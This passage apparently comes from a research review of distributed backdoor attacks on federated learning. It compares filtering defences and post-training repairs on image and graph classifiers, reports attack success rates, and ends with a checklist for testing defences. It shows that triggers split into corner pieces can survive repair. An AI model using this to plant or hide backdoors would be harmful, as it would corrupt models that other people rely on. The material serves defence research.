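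Some of these ASRs may reflect ordinary mistakes rather than a backdoor. At a clean accuracy of 84.5%, such mistakes alone could produce an ASR of up to 17%, so the 9.4% under Multi-Krum is consistent with complete protection. The complete trigger's ASRs under FLAME and FLTrust are 7.1 and 5.5 points above the most that mistakes alone could produce in each case, so neither defence fully blocked that backdoor.

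A filter that admits very few updates should be especially effective against a split trigger. Of the roughly 80 malicious updates, Multi-Krum would admit about four if each attacker used the complete trigger, and each of those would carry the whole pattern. If each attacker used a single piece, it would admit only about three, too few to deliver all four pieces. FLTrust admits most malicious updates but reduces their influence, so its admission rate is a poor measure of how well it protects the model.

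Clipping with noise did badly partly because Lian and colleagues chose a noise level that reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. Stronger settings reduced it by between 2.1 and 16.1 points in trials, and the final CIFAR-10 results don't show whether those settings would have stopped the attack. Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME to need less noise, because noise strong enough to remove a backdoor can badly damage the model. FLAME filters and shrinks the updates before adding noise.

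On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the small convolutional network, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust kept every attack below 3% ASR. Under clipping with noise, the complete trigger still reached 66.2% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 2.2% for single pieces and 11.8% for overlapping pairs. Without a defence, single pieces had often failed there too, but the pairs had reached about 94%, the same as the complete trigger. Clipping therefore seems to weaken partial triggers more than the complete one on that network.

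These results depend on implementation details. In their first CIFAR-10 runs, Lian and colleagues passed the network's batch-normalization statistics (running averages it uses to rescale its internal signals) through the defences along with the trained parameters, which broke the runs. After they corrected this, FLTrust admitted about 60% of malicious updates instead of 26%, and ASR rose under FLTrust but fell under Multi-Krum.

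The attack was also fairly easy to filter. Multi-Krum always rejects two updates, and with four attackers among 100 clients, the server selects more than two of them in fewer than 0.3% of rounds. The attackers used closely spaced bars and, unlike some other attackers, did not adapt their updates to the defence. Nobody has reported how well these filters work against the corner layout, where splitting helped most.

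FLAME was much less effective on the graph networks, where two of the five clients were malicious. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered ASR by only about ten points on two molecule datasets with two kinds of network. With a third kind, GraphSAGE, ASR rose and test accuracy fell sharply. The data and networks differ too much from those in the image experiments to attribute the weaker results to the share of attackers alone, but a defence that works when 4% of clients are malicious may well fail at 40%.

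### Repairing the finished model

A server can also try to remove a backdoor after training, without knowing who planted it. Lian and colleagues tried three repairs on CIFAR-10 models, using 100 clean images. Two of these were fine-tuning, which trains the model briefly on those images, and fine-pruning, which first removes the parts of the network that are least active on them and then fine-tunes the rest. Both lowered clean accuracy by around five points and left the backdoors in place. On VGG-11, ASR rose by two to five points.

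Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the target label to almost any image, then trains the model to label images correctly even when they contain that pattern. The ceiling in the table is the highest ASR that ordinary mistakes could produce at the repaired model's clean accuracy.

| Network, layout and training | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | Ceiling after repair | Best single piece after repair |
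|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together, complete trigger | 85.7% → 79.2% | 87.0% → 20.9% | 23% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, close together, single pieces | 85.9% → 78.4% | 86.4% → 11.7% | 24% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18, corners, complete trigger | 86.1% → 80.0% | 85.7% → 35.4% | 22% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-18, corners, single pieces | 85.8% → 80.3% | 92.7% → 58.4% | 22% | 11.2% |
| VGG-11, close together, complete trigger | 82.4% → 72.8% | 81.1% → 27.7% | 30% | 5.0% |
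| VGG-11, close together, single pieces | 81.9% → 73.2% | 75.4% → 19.0% | 30% | 23.3% |

When the bars were close together, average ASR fell below the ceiling in every case, so the repair may have removed those backdoors entirely, though it also lowered clean accuracy by six to ten points. The repair clearly failed when the bars were in the corners, especially after split training. Before the repair, the split backdoor's ASR was only 7.1 points higher than the complete one's. Afterwards the gap was 23.0 points, ranging from 13.0 to 47.7 across seeds.

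Lian and colleagues had worried that a repair might remove the complete trigger but leave one piece working. They looked for models in which the complete trigger fell below 20% but a single piece still reached 50%, and found none. The corner models had the opposite problem. After the repair, the best single piece scored only 11.2%, so testing single pieces alone would have made those models look nearly clean, but all four pieces together scored 58.4%. The weakened bars probably still added up, as single bars had in the 2020 attack.

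It is unclear why the corner pieces survive so well. The repair tests were exploratory and used only one configuration of each method, so a larger set of clean images or a better-tuned search might close the gap.

### What a defence test should report

Few published evaluations could detect any of this. Lian and colleagues audited fifteen papers, eleven on defences and four on attacks, and none measured whether single pieces of a DBA trigger still worked. Only one deliberately compared DBA with a complete trigger used by the same number of attackers. Three others included such an attack but didn't present it as a comparison with DBA. Where the papers report the attacker share, it ranges from 1% to 60% of clients. The FLAME paper doesn't give the number of DBA attackers. Lian and colleagues chose well-known papers rather than a random sample, so these counts can't be used to estimate rates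 for the whole field.

Their reporting checklist answers these gaps. The table adapts it for someone testing a defence.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers, and how many the server selected each round | A defence gets credit because few attackers took part |
| Malicious updates, their weight, poisoned images and trigger pixels | Two attacks look comparable but had different budgets |
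| The complete trigger with the same attackers and layout | An effect of attacker numbers looks like an effect of splitting |
| Position of the pieces and length of malicious training | A result for one layout gets applied to another |
| ASR of single pieces, combinations and the complete trigger | Part of the backdoor survives unnoticed |
| Clean accuracy whenever ASR is measured | A ruined model looks backdoored, or a useless one looks protected |
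| ASR after a stated number of honest-only rounds | Success during the attack looks like persistence |
| Share of malicious updates admitted | It is unclear whether the filter stopped the attack |
| Results for each seed | An average hides a mix of successes and failures |

Every defended run should be compared with an undefended one. In 17 of the 60 models trained on single pieces of the trigger, the complete trigger never reached 80% ASR even without a defence, and almost any defence would look effective against an attack that was already failing. Random client selection can have the same effect by reducing the number of attackers who take part. Forcing attackers into every round doesn't replace tests with random selection, though, because Dao and colleagues report that realistic participation exposed failures in recent defences.

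Clean accuracy matters for similar reasons. SADBA's highest ASRs came from a model that could barely classify ordinary photos, and a defence can damage a model about as badly. Xu and colleagues tested robust learning rate, a defence that adjusts each parameter's learning rate according to whether the clients' updates agree on its direction. On two datasets with two classes each, accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance level. On one of them, the defence also cut ASR by up to 60 points, so it would look successful if only ASR were reported.

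The 2026 comparison tested all its filters and repairs against attacks on federations of 100 clients, with ten updates per round. A much larger federation may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust in their ordinary forms cannot work with this method because they need to compare individual updates. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that can filter updates while keeping them private. Neural Cleanse avoids the problem because it needs only the finished model and some clean images.
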